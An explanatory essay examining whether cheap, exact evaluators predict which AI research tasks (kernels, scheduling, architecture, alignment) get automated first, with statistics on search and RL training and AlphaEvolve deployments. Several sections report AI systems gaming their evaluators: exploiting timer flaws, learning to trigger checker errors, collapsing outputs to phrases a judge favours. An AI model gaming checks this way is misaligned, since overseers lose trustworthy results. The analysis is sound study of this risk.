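# Evaluator availability as a predictor of which AI research tasks automate first

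## What the forecast says and the terms it uses

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that goes into building better AI systems. Toner, Beers and colleagues found in *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, that the leading AI companies already use their own best models for part of this work. A common forecast is that AI will first take over the parts whose results a program can score easily and exactly, such as the low-level software that makes AI chips run faster. In this forecast, the design of new models and the choice of their training data come next, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, comes last.

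The order in which research tasks are automated affects the pace of AI progress. A company with a fixed stock of chips can still improve its models through better algorithms and code, and if AI does more of that work, progress may speed up without new hardware. This is called software-only acceleration, and how far it can go depends on which tasks AI takes over and which still need people. The order also matters for safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, so new capabilities could arrive before the safeguards they require.

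### What AI R&D consists of

Definitions of AI research differ on whether to include safety work. Toner and colleagues count only work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including chip design and manufacture, while Chan and colleagues also count safety and security research. The forecast needs the wider definition because it ranks alignment against other AI research tasks.

Economists track automation with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but its entries are far too broad to serve as a detailed list of AI R&D tasks. The research group Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) later used this list to sort the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to coding agents. In the *decide* phase, people choose what to work on, what to continue and where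 to put resources. They then *design* experiments and engineering plans, *build* code and datasets, *run* training and tests while maintaining the hardware, *analyze* the results, and *communicate* them. Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt and acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways quite unlike today's human workflow. Because the list is based on that workflow, it would miss those ways of making progress.

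Some phases are much easier to score than others. Tests can check much of the code written in the build phase. Deciding depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing and which results to trust. Whether such a choice was right may not be clear for months, if ever.

The forecast cuts AI R&D along another line, by subject:

- A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Kernel engineers rewrite it so that the chip finishes sooner, for instance by changing the size of the blocks into which it splits a large multiplication.
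- A compiler translates a model's code, step by step, into instructions for a particular chip. Compiler work improves the choices along the way about memory access and the order of operations.
- Scheduling assigns jobs to the machines in a data center, so that a machine does not run out of memory while its processors stand idle.
- Architecture is the layout of the neural network itself, and researchers look for layouts that learn more from the same amount of computation.
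- Work on training data means collecting, filtering, mixing and generating the material from which a model learns.
- Alignment research develops ways to make AI systems act as people intend and to notice when they do not. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, includes oversight and honesty, predictable behavior in new situations, and the study of what goes on inside a model.

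Each subject passes through all six phases. Someone has to decide whether a particular kernel is worth building, and a timer can't help with that decision. "Kernels first" therefore applies mostly to building and testing kernels, and less to a kernel team's job as a whole.

### Evaluators and verifier's law

An evaluator is anything that assesses the quality of a candidate result. It may be a test suite, a timer, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a model acting as judge, or a person. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), which describes a Google DeepMind coding agent of the same name, uses a narrower, formal definition. Its evaluator is a function that takes a solution and returns a set of numbers, which the system tries to raise.

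Evaluators differ in reliability. Let *q(x)* be the quality somebody wants in a candidate *x*, and *s(x)* the score the evaluator gives it. An exact evaluator is a program for which *s(x)* equals *q(x)*, or very nearly, even for the odd candidates that a long search turns up. For a kernel, such a program measures the running time and compares the output with that of a trusted version, though these tests can miss a rare error. A proxy evaluator is an easier measurement used in place of *q*. For example, researchers often train a small model and use its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, to estimate how good a large model of the same design would be. Gaming the evaluator means raising *s* without doing what *s* was meant to measure, and any gap between *s* and *q* makes this possible. Closing those gaps takes human work even when the goal seems clearly defined. *ThetaEvolve* (2025),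 which describes a system for open mathematical problems, tells users that they must design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand and take care over corner cases.

The remaining kind of evaluator is a judge, a person or model that scores work by judgment. Judges can be very good, but they are not guaranteed to be right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, to fuzzy, where criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Saying whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy by this standard, because the rule is hard to write down, yet people do it well. A task without an exact evaluator can therefore still have a usable one. The paper's main concern is a narrower class of fuzzy tasks on which human judgment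 is systematically flawed.

The best-known statement of why all this should matter for automation dates from 2025. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that many problems are easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in and a moment to verify. Some run the other way: anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, and testing it takes years. Verifier's law holds that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on that task; Wei calls the two "proportional". Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

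1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a verdict on any one solution takes seconds.
3. Checking at scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. A graded reward: the check ranks many solutions to the same problem, where a bare pass or fail would not.

Wei's evidence is the history of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade had the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. As Wei also observes, a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular. Wei uses "proportional" loosely to mean "rises with".

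Wei adds that people can improve verifiability by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough test suite makes a coding exercise nearly as easy to check. The availability of an evaluator therefore depends partly on whether someone has built one, and an area's place in the order of automation can change when someone does.

### Evaluators in training and evaluators at work

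An evaluator can help at two times, and discussions of verifier's law often don't distinguish between them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI will do well, and adds that one can optimize a verifiable task "directly or via reinforcement learning".

Verifiable-reward training uses an evaluator to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, an automatic check of each answer supplies a reward, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The trained model may then apply what it learned to problems that have no evaluator.

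The direct route is evaluator-guided search, which happens while the model works on a problem. The model proposes programs, the evaluator scores them, and the model then varies the best ones. This can work without further training of the model. It does require an evaluator for the specific problem being solved. Wei states verifier's law in terms of training, but his main example, AlphaEvolve, uses search. He acknowledges the difference and compares the method to overfitting on a single problem, which is harmless when that problem is the only one anyone wants solved. *ThetaEvolve* combines search and training by continuing to train the model while it works on an open problem.

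Suppose a model learns to reason on coding and mathematics problems with automatic checks, then writes a good plan for a study that no program can score. Evaluators may have been essential to its training, but it had none when it wrote the plan. This case could support the forecast or count against it, depending on whether the forecaster meant evaluators available during training or during the task itself.

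### Three grades of "automated"

Strictly defined, a task is automated when AI does it to a usable standard without human steering. Anything short of that is partial automation. Epoch AI uses a finer scale, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, but a person still supervises it, redirects it and approves the output.

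The evidence on AI R&D mostly reaches one of three grades, which are easy to confuse:

- *Expert-beating*: AI outscores human experts on a fixed task. People may have chosen the task, written the evaluator and thrown out the failures.
- *Unsteered*: AI gets from the request to the result with no human correction on the way.
- *In production*: a company runs the result in systems that it depends on.

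A result can reach production without meeting the standard for the unsteered grade. Google runs a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve across its data centers, although people framed the problem and supplied the evaluator. There is also a wide gap in practice between doing a task and doing it unsteered. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is partial automation by the strict definition. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which OpenAI's agents had succeeded in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

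### The forecast as an ordering that can fail

Fix one grade, and let *t* be the date at which AI reaches it in a given area. The forecast is then:

*t*(kernels, compilers, scheduling) < *t*(architecture, training data) < *t*(alignment)

Holding the grade fixed keeps the comparison fair. A kernel in production and an alignment method that beats experts on one benchmark are at different grades, so comparing them doesn't show which task automates first.

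The ranking follows from Wei's five properties. Kernel work has all of them. Compiler work is similar, and in scheduling a simulator that replays past workloads can score a new rule, and the operator can then check the simulator against the real data center. The real test of an architecture or a dataset is a full-sized training run, which is slow and too expensive to repeat for thousands of candidates. Tests on small models are faster but noisier, because what helps a small model may not help a large one. In alignment, researchers can't measure the true outcome at all. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure stand-ins and then have to judge how much these reveal. Lermen also ranks capabilities above alignment, and adds that existing verifiable-reward training suits capabilities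 better.

People who agree on the ordering can still mean different things by it. The strongest version holds that an exact evaluator is *necessary*, so AI cannot automate a task until one exists. Without the word "exact", the claim would be nearly empty, because a person also counts as an evaluator. Novikov and colleagues accept a limit of this kind for AlphaEvolve, whose need for an automated metric rules out tasks that require manual experiments. But that limit comes from AlphaEvolve's design and does not apply to a model that works without such an evaluation loop. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, ties the reliability of any AI system for science to independent checks on the consequences of its hypotheses. However, Li also accepts laboratory experiments and statistical tests as checks, and the requirement concerns what a system is justified in claiming rather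 than what it can do.

A weaker version is that evaluators *set the order*. AI can automate tasks that lack an exact evaluator, but does so later. Wei's expectation of a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others, suggests this version. An even weaker version is that evaluators *set only the speed*. An exact evaluator makes improvement faster, but the order in which tasks are automated also depends on how hard the work is, how much a company stands to gain, and how good the models were to begin with. A judgment task that models could already do nearly well enough could then be automated before a very hard task with an exact evaluator. Taken literally, Wei's sentence about ease of training commits him only to this last version.

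The forecast could get the order right for reasons other than evaluator availability. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI R&D from software and hardware engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership. This order is much like the forecast's, but the tasks further along it are longer, draw on a broader range of information and demand more experience. Kernel work tends to be both easy to score and self-contained, so its early automation would fit either explanation. Showing that the evaluator matters requires tasks that are easy to score but not self-contained, or self-contained but hard to score.

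Several observations would count against the forecast:

- AI automates a research task that had no exact evaluator. One clear case sinks the necessary version, although its defenders could fall back on the evaluators used in training on other tasks.
- An area reaches a given grade before one that stands above it in the order, for example if AI did alignment theory unsteered while people still tuned kernels by hand. This would break the ordering, and the speed version would survive it.
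- Areas with exact evaluators improve no faster than areas with proxies or judges, for similar effort and similar difficulty. That would hurt even the speed version.
- Somebody builds a good evaluator for an area that lacked one, and the pace of automation there does not change.
- Among tasks of equal length and difficulty, the evaluator no longer predicts which one AI automates first.

Alignment problems need to be classified separately because they differ in how easily they can be evaluated. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) distinguishes problems that already have public benchmarks, such as deception and compliance with harmful requests, from the problem of overseeing systems that outperform their overseers. Early automation of the benchmarked problems would count against "alignment last" as a claim about whole research areas, but it is what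 the evaluator theory predicts. Tasks have to be classified before the results are known, however. If a task is judged to have had an evaluator whenever AI succeeds at it, no result can count against the theory. Toner and colleagues met the same difficulty at their workshop, where participants who expected fast automation and those who expected slow automation both held assumptions that would explain away contrary evidence.

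Another difficulty in dating the automation of alignment research is that a company could hand much of the work to AI early and get output that looks convincing but is wrong, which is the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe. Heavy use would then show that the company trusted the work, but not whether the work met a usable standard.

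## Why cheap, exact evaluators should speed up automation in theory

An evaluator can speed up automation through search or training. Simple statistics gives a rough idea of how much search and training improve when checks become cheaper or more exact, and where the improvements stop.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose a model writes *N* versions of a kernel. Their true quality varies around an average with standard deviation *s* (here a single number, unlike the score *s(x)* above). The evaluator measures each version with a random error of standard deviation *e*, and the system keeps the version that scores highest. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the pick beats the average version by an expected

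*M(N)* · *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

where *M(N)* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula follows in two steps. Measured scores vary more than true quality does, with a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²), so the top score lies *M(N)* · √(*s*² + *e*²) above the average. Part of that lead is luck, and only the fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of it reflects quality. Multiplying the lead by the fraction gives the formula.

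*M(N)* grows very slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives *M(N)* ≈ (0.2069 ln ln *N* + 0.942)⁴ for *N* from 2 to 100 million. For 1,000 candidates, *M(N)* is about 3.24, so an exact evaluator gains about 3.24*s*. If the measurement error is three times the spread in quality, the same 1,000 candidates gain only about 1.02*s*, which an exact evaluator would get from four candidates.

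The gain also shrinks as *s* does, so no evaluator helps much when the candidates are nearly alike. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, encountered this when choosing among eight sets of instructions for a simulated airline-service agent. They weakened the evaluator by randomly flipping a growing share of its verdicts. The loss from choosing with the weakened evaluator rose from zero to 6.7 percentage points of tasks solved, but the trend was not statistically significant. A perfect evaluator's choice would have beaten the average candidate by only 6.9 points, so even a random pick lost little.

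### What a fixed budget buys

A budget of $1,000 pays for 100,000 exact checks at one cent each, and *M* is about 4.4. At $100 each, it pays for ten checks, and *M* is about 1.5. Checks that are 10,000 times cheaper therefore yield slightly less than three times the gain.

Noise can wipe out even this advantage. If the one-cent check has an error three times the spread, 100,000 of them gain about 1.4*s*, slightly less than ten exact checks at $100 each. Exactness can therefore matter more than price in a single round of selection. Cheap proxies that track the real goal poorly, as the loss of a very small model might, can be worse than a few expensive exact checks.

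Cheap checks help more over repeated rounds, when each round builds on the last. Suppose that every round starts from the previous winner and that its new variants are, on average, as good as that winner, with the same spread *s*. With an exact evaluator, 100 rounds of 1,000 cheap checks then gain 324*s* in total, more than a hundred times the 2.8*s* gained from ten checks arranged as five rounds of two.

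Real programs improve less steadily, because most changes to a good program make it worse. Suppose the average variant is 3*s* worse than its parent, and the system keeps the parent whenever no variant beats it. A round of 1,000 checks then gains a little over a quarter of *s* on average, while a round of ten gains about 0.004*s*. When improvements are this rare, total progress rises almost in proportion to the number of checks, so cutting the price of a check increases the progress a fixed budget can buy by nearly the same factor. The gains end when the program approaches a limit such as the top speed of the chip.

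Slow checks also limit the number of rounds. A check that finishes in seconds allows thousands of rounds a day, while a test that needs a two-week training run allows 26 a year, however large the budget. Wei gives speed of iteration as a main reason for verifier's law, and the calculation supports that reason for search.

How much repeated rounds help depends on the budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per result. Independent sampling, which doesn't use earlier attempts, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling, which builds on earlier attempts, did so on six. Twenty dollars may be too little for many rounds to help. Because the sequential method also builds on earlier work, its success is stronger evidence against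 elaborate evolutionary machinery than against repeated rounds.

### When a few bad candidates pass

So far the errors have been small and random, but a checker can also accept a candidate that is simply wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a system that draws many answers and submits one of those its checker accepts. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are correct, τ the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. As the number of draws grows, the success rate levels off at

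τ*p* / (τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 1% of the model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts all of those along with 1% of the wrong ones, the success rate never rises above about 50%. On a harder problem, where only 0.1% of answers are correct, the same checker limits it to about 9%. With few draws, the checker's errors have little effect, because the draws rarely include a wrong answer that it accepts. The errors begin to matter in longer searches, which become practical when checking takes few resources.

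In Iyengar's data on competition mathematics, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems when sampled enough times, but its most common answer was correct for about 43%. Adding judges does not necessarily help, because their errors overlap. In one test set, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight model judges.

A search for the highest score can do even worse. Suppose one kernel in a thousand exploits a flaw in the timer and appears faster than any kernel that doesn't. A search over ten candidates will pick such a kernel about 1% of the time, one over 1,000 about 63% of the time, and one over 100,000 almost always. A test suite that was good enough for human engineers, who submit a few honest attempts, may therefore fail as the evaluator for a search.

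On harder tasks, a larger share of the candidates that pass are bad. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong the more attempts the model needed to find it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that false passes can make zero the best number of attempts, if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than accepting a right one does good.

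The problem gets worse over repeated rounds because the system uses the results it has accepted to produce its next candidates. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI discovery, shows that if the false-pass rate stays fixed while new valid results become harder to find, invalid results can enter the system's collection faster than valid ones. Someone therefore has to keep repairing the evaluator during the search, which is one reason even kernel work may need human labor for longer than the simple theory suggests.

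### Training a model on checked answers

Verifiable-reward training also starts from many scored attempts, but it changes the model's weights instead of keeping a winner. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of it in four steps:

1. The model samples a group of *G* answers, *y*₁ to *y*_G, to one prompt *x*.
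2. The checker gives each answer a reward *r*ᵢ, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The trainer compares each reward with the rest of the group: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
4. The trainer changes the weights θ by η · (1/*G*) · Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*).

Here π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*ᵢ, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability, and η sets the step size. Answers with a positive *A*ᵢ become more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight pass, each of those gets *A* = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +2.65, so a rare success gets more weight in the update.

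If all eight pass or all eight fail, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. As Rad and colleagues point out, this kind of training can strengthen only answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. Even with an exact evaluator, automation therefore requires a model that sometimes succeeds, which is a reason to expect some very hard tasks with perfect evaluators to be automated late.

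The theory suggests that an evaluator doesn't need to be exact if its errors are random. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends on *J*, the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect evaluator has *J* = 1. As *J* falls toward zero, the model learns more slowly, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. In their mathematical model, evaluator errors delay the final result but don't change it as long as *J* stays positive.

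*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, collects error rates for different kinds of checker. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These rates give a *J* of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If the errors were random, training with the language model as checker would proceed at somewhat more than half the speed of training with the rule-based one, which fits the version of the forecast in which evaluators affect only the speed.

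Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still improved from about 5% to 72% on the mathematics set, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, so the simple theory doesn't hold for every model.

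Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In one arithmetic experiment from the same review, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The trained model ended at 0.6% accuracy, while a model trained on clean rewards reached 85.6%. In another experiment, a model judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had already used rule-based rewards for its reasoning tasks because its developers had seen models game learned reward models during large-scale training.

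Program checks have exploitable gaps too, although a gap need not ruin the training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 tasks with their original tests, about three per task, and again with about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the undeserved reward went to code that was wrong. But on new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The rewarded wrong programs were mostly mistakes the model had already made before training, and training did not make them more common. The experiment used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, so it doesn't show what a stronger model would discover in a longer run.

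Training can also help with tasks that have no evaluator if the skills carry over. *DeepSeekMath* reported gains outside the domain of its training tasks. If reasoning skills carry over to research planning, the gap between checkable tasks and judgment tasks would be smaller than the search calculation implies. Developers can also train on judgment tasks directly, for instance with rubric rewards, where a model grades answers against written criteria.

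### Do better evaluators go with more self-improvement?

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve their own outputs, training, evaluators or research methods. They rank the signals that such systems rely on:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, never accept a false result, provided that someone has stated the problem correctly.
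2. Execution feedback, such as tests and benchmarks, is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.
3. Learned judges, including reward models and language models that grade, are only as good as their own competence, and a system can learn to please them.
4. Self-assessment, such as a model's confidence in its answer, is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

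They find that demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which searched for mathematical constructions, used the top two kinds of signal. In one study at the bottom of the ranking, models from three providers criticized their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. With a single outside check in the third round, they started making progress again.

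Chen, Wang and Qu rightly call the pattern qualitative and "not a measured law". They did not score the 1,250 papers for strength of improvement or compare such scores across types of signal. They also suspect that researchers are drawn to problems where results are easy to check, because experiments there are quick and easy to publish. More attempts would produce more successes even if the evaluator made each attempt no more likely to succeed.

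A second survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), sorts evaluators in a similar order, with eight tiers running from proof checkers through executable tests and physical experiments down to human judgment, weak signals and a model's opinion. The clearest audited successes it found all pair a model with an automatic verifier. This is partly true by definition, because a result that nobody can check cannot become an audited success. Neither survey isolates the effect of the evaluator, which requires an experiment that changes only the checks. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind, which found no benefit from stricter checks, though it used a very small model to propose the candidates.

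The ranking also leaves out the work of coming up with research directions and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that this work comes before the ranking, which compares signals for a goal that someone has already chosen. Given a proposed direction, a judge can assess whether it is sound, and people can test how good the judge is, but better evaluators would not by themselves automate the earlier work.

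### Guidance and verdict as separate jobs

A task's evaluator does two jobs, which the forecast doesn't distinguish. It guides the search by indicating where to look next, and it judges the final result. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research systems should keep these jobs separate, as fuzz testing does.

A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs by feeding another program huge numbers of altered inputs. Almost no input causes a crash, so crashes alone would provide little information about which inputs to try next. The fuzzer therefore records which parts of the code each input reaches, and makes further changes to the inputs that reach new code. This record, called coverage, guides the search, but confirming a bug still requires a crash or a failed safety check.

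Many research tasks could likewise use a cheap signal for guidance and an expensive test at the end. If half of the earlier $1,000 budget goes to 50,000 one-cent checks with an error of three times the spread, and the other half to exact checks of the five candidates that scored highest, the expected gain is about 2.35*s*. Spending the whole budget on noisy checks gains 1.4*s*, and spending it all on exact checks gains 1.5*s*. Architecture research already works much like this, using small models for guidance and a few large training runs for the final test. A task without a cheap exact evaluator may therefore be easier to automate than the forecast implies.

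The information a check returns can matter as much as the time or compute it takes. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) used a simple search program, with no language model, to look for the right logic program among 2,187 candidates. With only yes-or-no answers, the search needed 1,094 checks on average. When the checker also returned an input on which the candidate failed, the search could rule out every other candidate that failed on that input, and the average dropped to about ten. Both methods solved every problem, so the extra information made the search faster without making new problems solvable.

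He and colleagues set three requirements for a guidance signal: it must take few resources to compute and be informative for every candidate, it must correlate with real progress, and it must still do so when a system optimizes for it. Coverage only partly meets the second requirement, because fuzzers with more coverage tend to find more bugs, but the one with the most coverage does not always find the most. Nobody has yet shown that any signal for open research meets all three.

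He and colleagues demonstrate their method with a single comparison, in which an AI agent had to discover the law governing particles in a simulated world. In one run, the agent could see how well its current law fitted its data and which conditions it had not yet tried. It noticed that the fit was poor, guessed that the particles came in several species, and found the law. A hidden grader gave its explanation full marks. Without those readings, the same agent made predictions accurate enough to pass, but its explanation was wrong and scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. They present the result as proof that the method can work, not as a measure of how often it does.

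A search performs worse when the score that guides it also decides which solution to submit. On a benchmark of machine-learning competitions that He and colleagues cite, agents submitted whichever solution had scored best on their own validation data. Submitting the solution that scored best on the hidden test would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This problem is harder in alignment research, because its most important questions have no safe final test.

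### Rival predictors

Tasks with good evaluators tend to have other features that make automation easier. Five of these features give rival forecasts:

- *Task length.* AI automates short tasks first, because a long task offers more chances to go wrong and demands more context.
- *Training data.* AI automates tasks first if people have left many worked examples.
- *Commercial value.* Companies put their effort where it earns or saves the most.
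- *Cost of one trial.* AI improves fastest where a new attempt is cheap to make and try out, whether or not the verdict on it is exact.
- *Tolerance of error.* People hand over a task sooner if a mistake does little harm.

Economists already use some of these features. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a measure by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of how well tasks suit machine learning. The measure gives equal weight to 23 factors. Availability of data is one of them, and low stakes count in favor of automation.

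The table lists tasks on which the evaluator forecast and each rival disagree:

| Rival predictor | Good evaluator, but the rival predicts late automation | No exact evaluator, but the rival predicts early automation |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Moving a large training codebase to a new type of chip, with tests and timers to check the result | Deciding in a few minutes whether an odd result is a bug or a finding |
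| Training data | Writing kernels for a new chip with almost no public code | Writing the introduction to a research paper |
| Commercial value | Speeding up an operation that few models use | Choosing the mix of training data for a flagship model |
| Cost of one trial | Cutting the time that a full-sized training run takes to reach a set loss | Rewording a chatbot's instructions to make its answers friendlier |
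| Tolerance of error | Rewriting a kernel for a major training run, where a rare fault could spoil weeks of work | Brainstorming experiments, where people can ignore the bad ideas |

The evaluator forecast gains support if AI automates the tasks in the middle column first, and the rival forecast in that row gains support if AI automates those on the right first. One pair of tasks is weak evidence because any two tasks differ in several ways.

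The rival predictors are also linked to evaluator availability. Longer work is harder to check. A study that Zhang cites found that the verification gap for coding agents widened by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the code. An exact evaluator can create training data, because every solution that passes can be used as a worked example. Commercial value can lead to new evaluators, since a company that spends heavily on chips has good reason to pay for a careful kernel test suite. In that case, commercial value may speed up automation through the evaluator, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two "really" predicts automation.

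The forecast already accounts for part of the cost of a trial, because it concerns evaluators that are cheap as well as exact. The distinction between cheap and exact still matters when a person has to judge the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models automation as a race between the falling cost of having a machine do a task and the cost of having a person verify it. Verification costs depend on expert time and rise when feedback is slow. On this model, a task could become very cheap for AI to attempt but remain expensive to hand over, because someone still has to wait for the outcome and judge it.

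## Deployed systems for kernels, compilers and scheduling

The strongest evidence for the forecast comes from AI-written programs that companies now run. Most of them schedule jobs, speed up kernels or make compiled software smaller, and each came from a process that scored candidate programs automatically.

Google DeepMind built three forerunners of today's systems. AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning to find ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications, which a computer can check exactly. AlphaDev (2023) also used reinforcement learning, to search for low-level code, and found faster routines for sorting short lists. The developers of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project, added these routines to its C++ library. FunSearch (2023) used a language model to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of attempts, so each check had to finish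 within about 20 minutes on one processor. According to Novikov and colleagues, its successor AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of attempts, so a check can take hours. Because better models need fewer attempts, some tasks that now take too much computing time to score repeatedly may become practical without any change to the evaluator.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

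The rule that Borg, Google's cluster manager, uses to place jobs on machines is a convenient example of how AlphaEvolve works.

1. An engineer supplies a seed program that already runs, with special comments around the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. For Borg, the seed was the rule then in use, a function that scores each available machine for a waiting job.
2. The engineer also supplies the evaluator, in this case a simulator of Google's data centers that uses records of past workloads.
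3. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with a few other earlier programs and their scores.
4. A language model proposes an edit, listing the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. A fast Gemini model produces many proposals, and a slower, stronger one adds occasional better ones.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program. Small tests can come first, so that faulty programs drop out before the expensive ones.
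6. The new program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a variety of good programs as well as the top scorers, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

AlphaEvolve then repeats steps 3 to 6 on its own, thousands of times if necessary.

The rule it found for Borg fits on one line. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

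−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when *c* equals *m*, so they favor machines on which the job uses up processors and memory at the same rate and doesn't exhaust one while the other stands idle. A machine on which the job would take 20% of both scores −2.4. One on which it would take 10% of the free processor capacity and 40% of the free memory scores −4.75.

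The new rule also beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then rolled it out to all its data centers. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise stand idle. When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, they reported that the rule had been in production for more than a year.

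### What Google put into use

The 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve covers four uses inside Google, including the scheduling rule:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Evaluator | Gain | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg's rule for placing jobs | Simulator with past workloads, then a test on unseen recent ones | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | In production |
| Block sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | Running time on Google's AI chips (TPUs), with half of the real input sizes held back for testing | 23% faster on average; 1% less total training time | In production |
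| Compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a standard kernel for the attention step in language models | Running time, plus comparison with the original's output on random inputs | Up to 32.5% faster; 15% for the code around it | Test result |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Chip area and power, plus verification that the circuit still worked | Unnecessary bits removed | Added to the design of a coming TPU |

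A few days of automated search replaced weeks or months of engineering work on the kernel. The circuit change is weaker evidence than it sounds, because software used later in the design process independently found the same simplification.

In both production cases, AlphaEvolve could change how well the system performed but could not make its output wrong. Borg uses the rule to rank only machines that can already run the job, and the block sizes affect only how the chip divides up a multiplication. The evaluator therefore only had to measure performance. The edits to FlashAttention and the circuit could have introduced errors, and testing on random inputs can't rule out every error, so human experts confirmed that the attention code was correct for all possible inputs, and TPU designers checked the circuit. The scheduling and kernel evaluators were close to exact partly because engineers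 had limited what AlphaEvolve could change.

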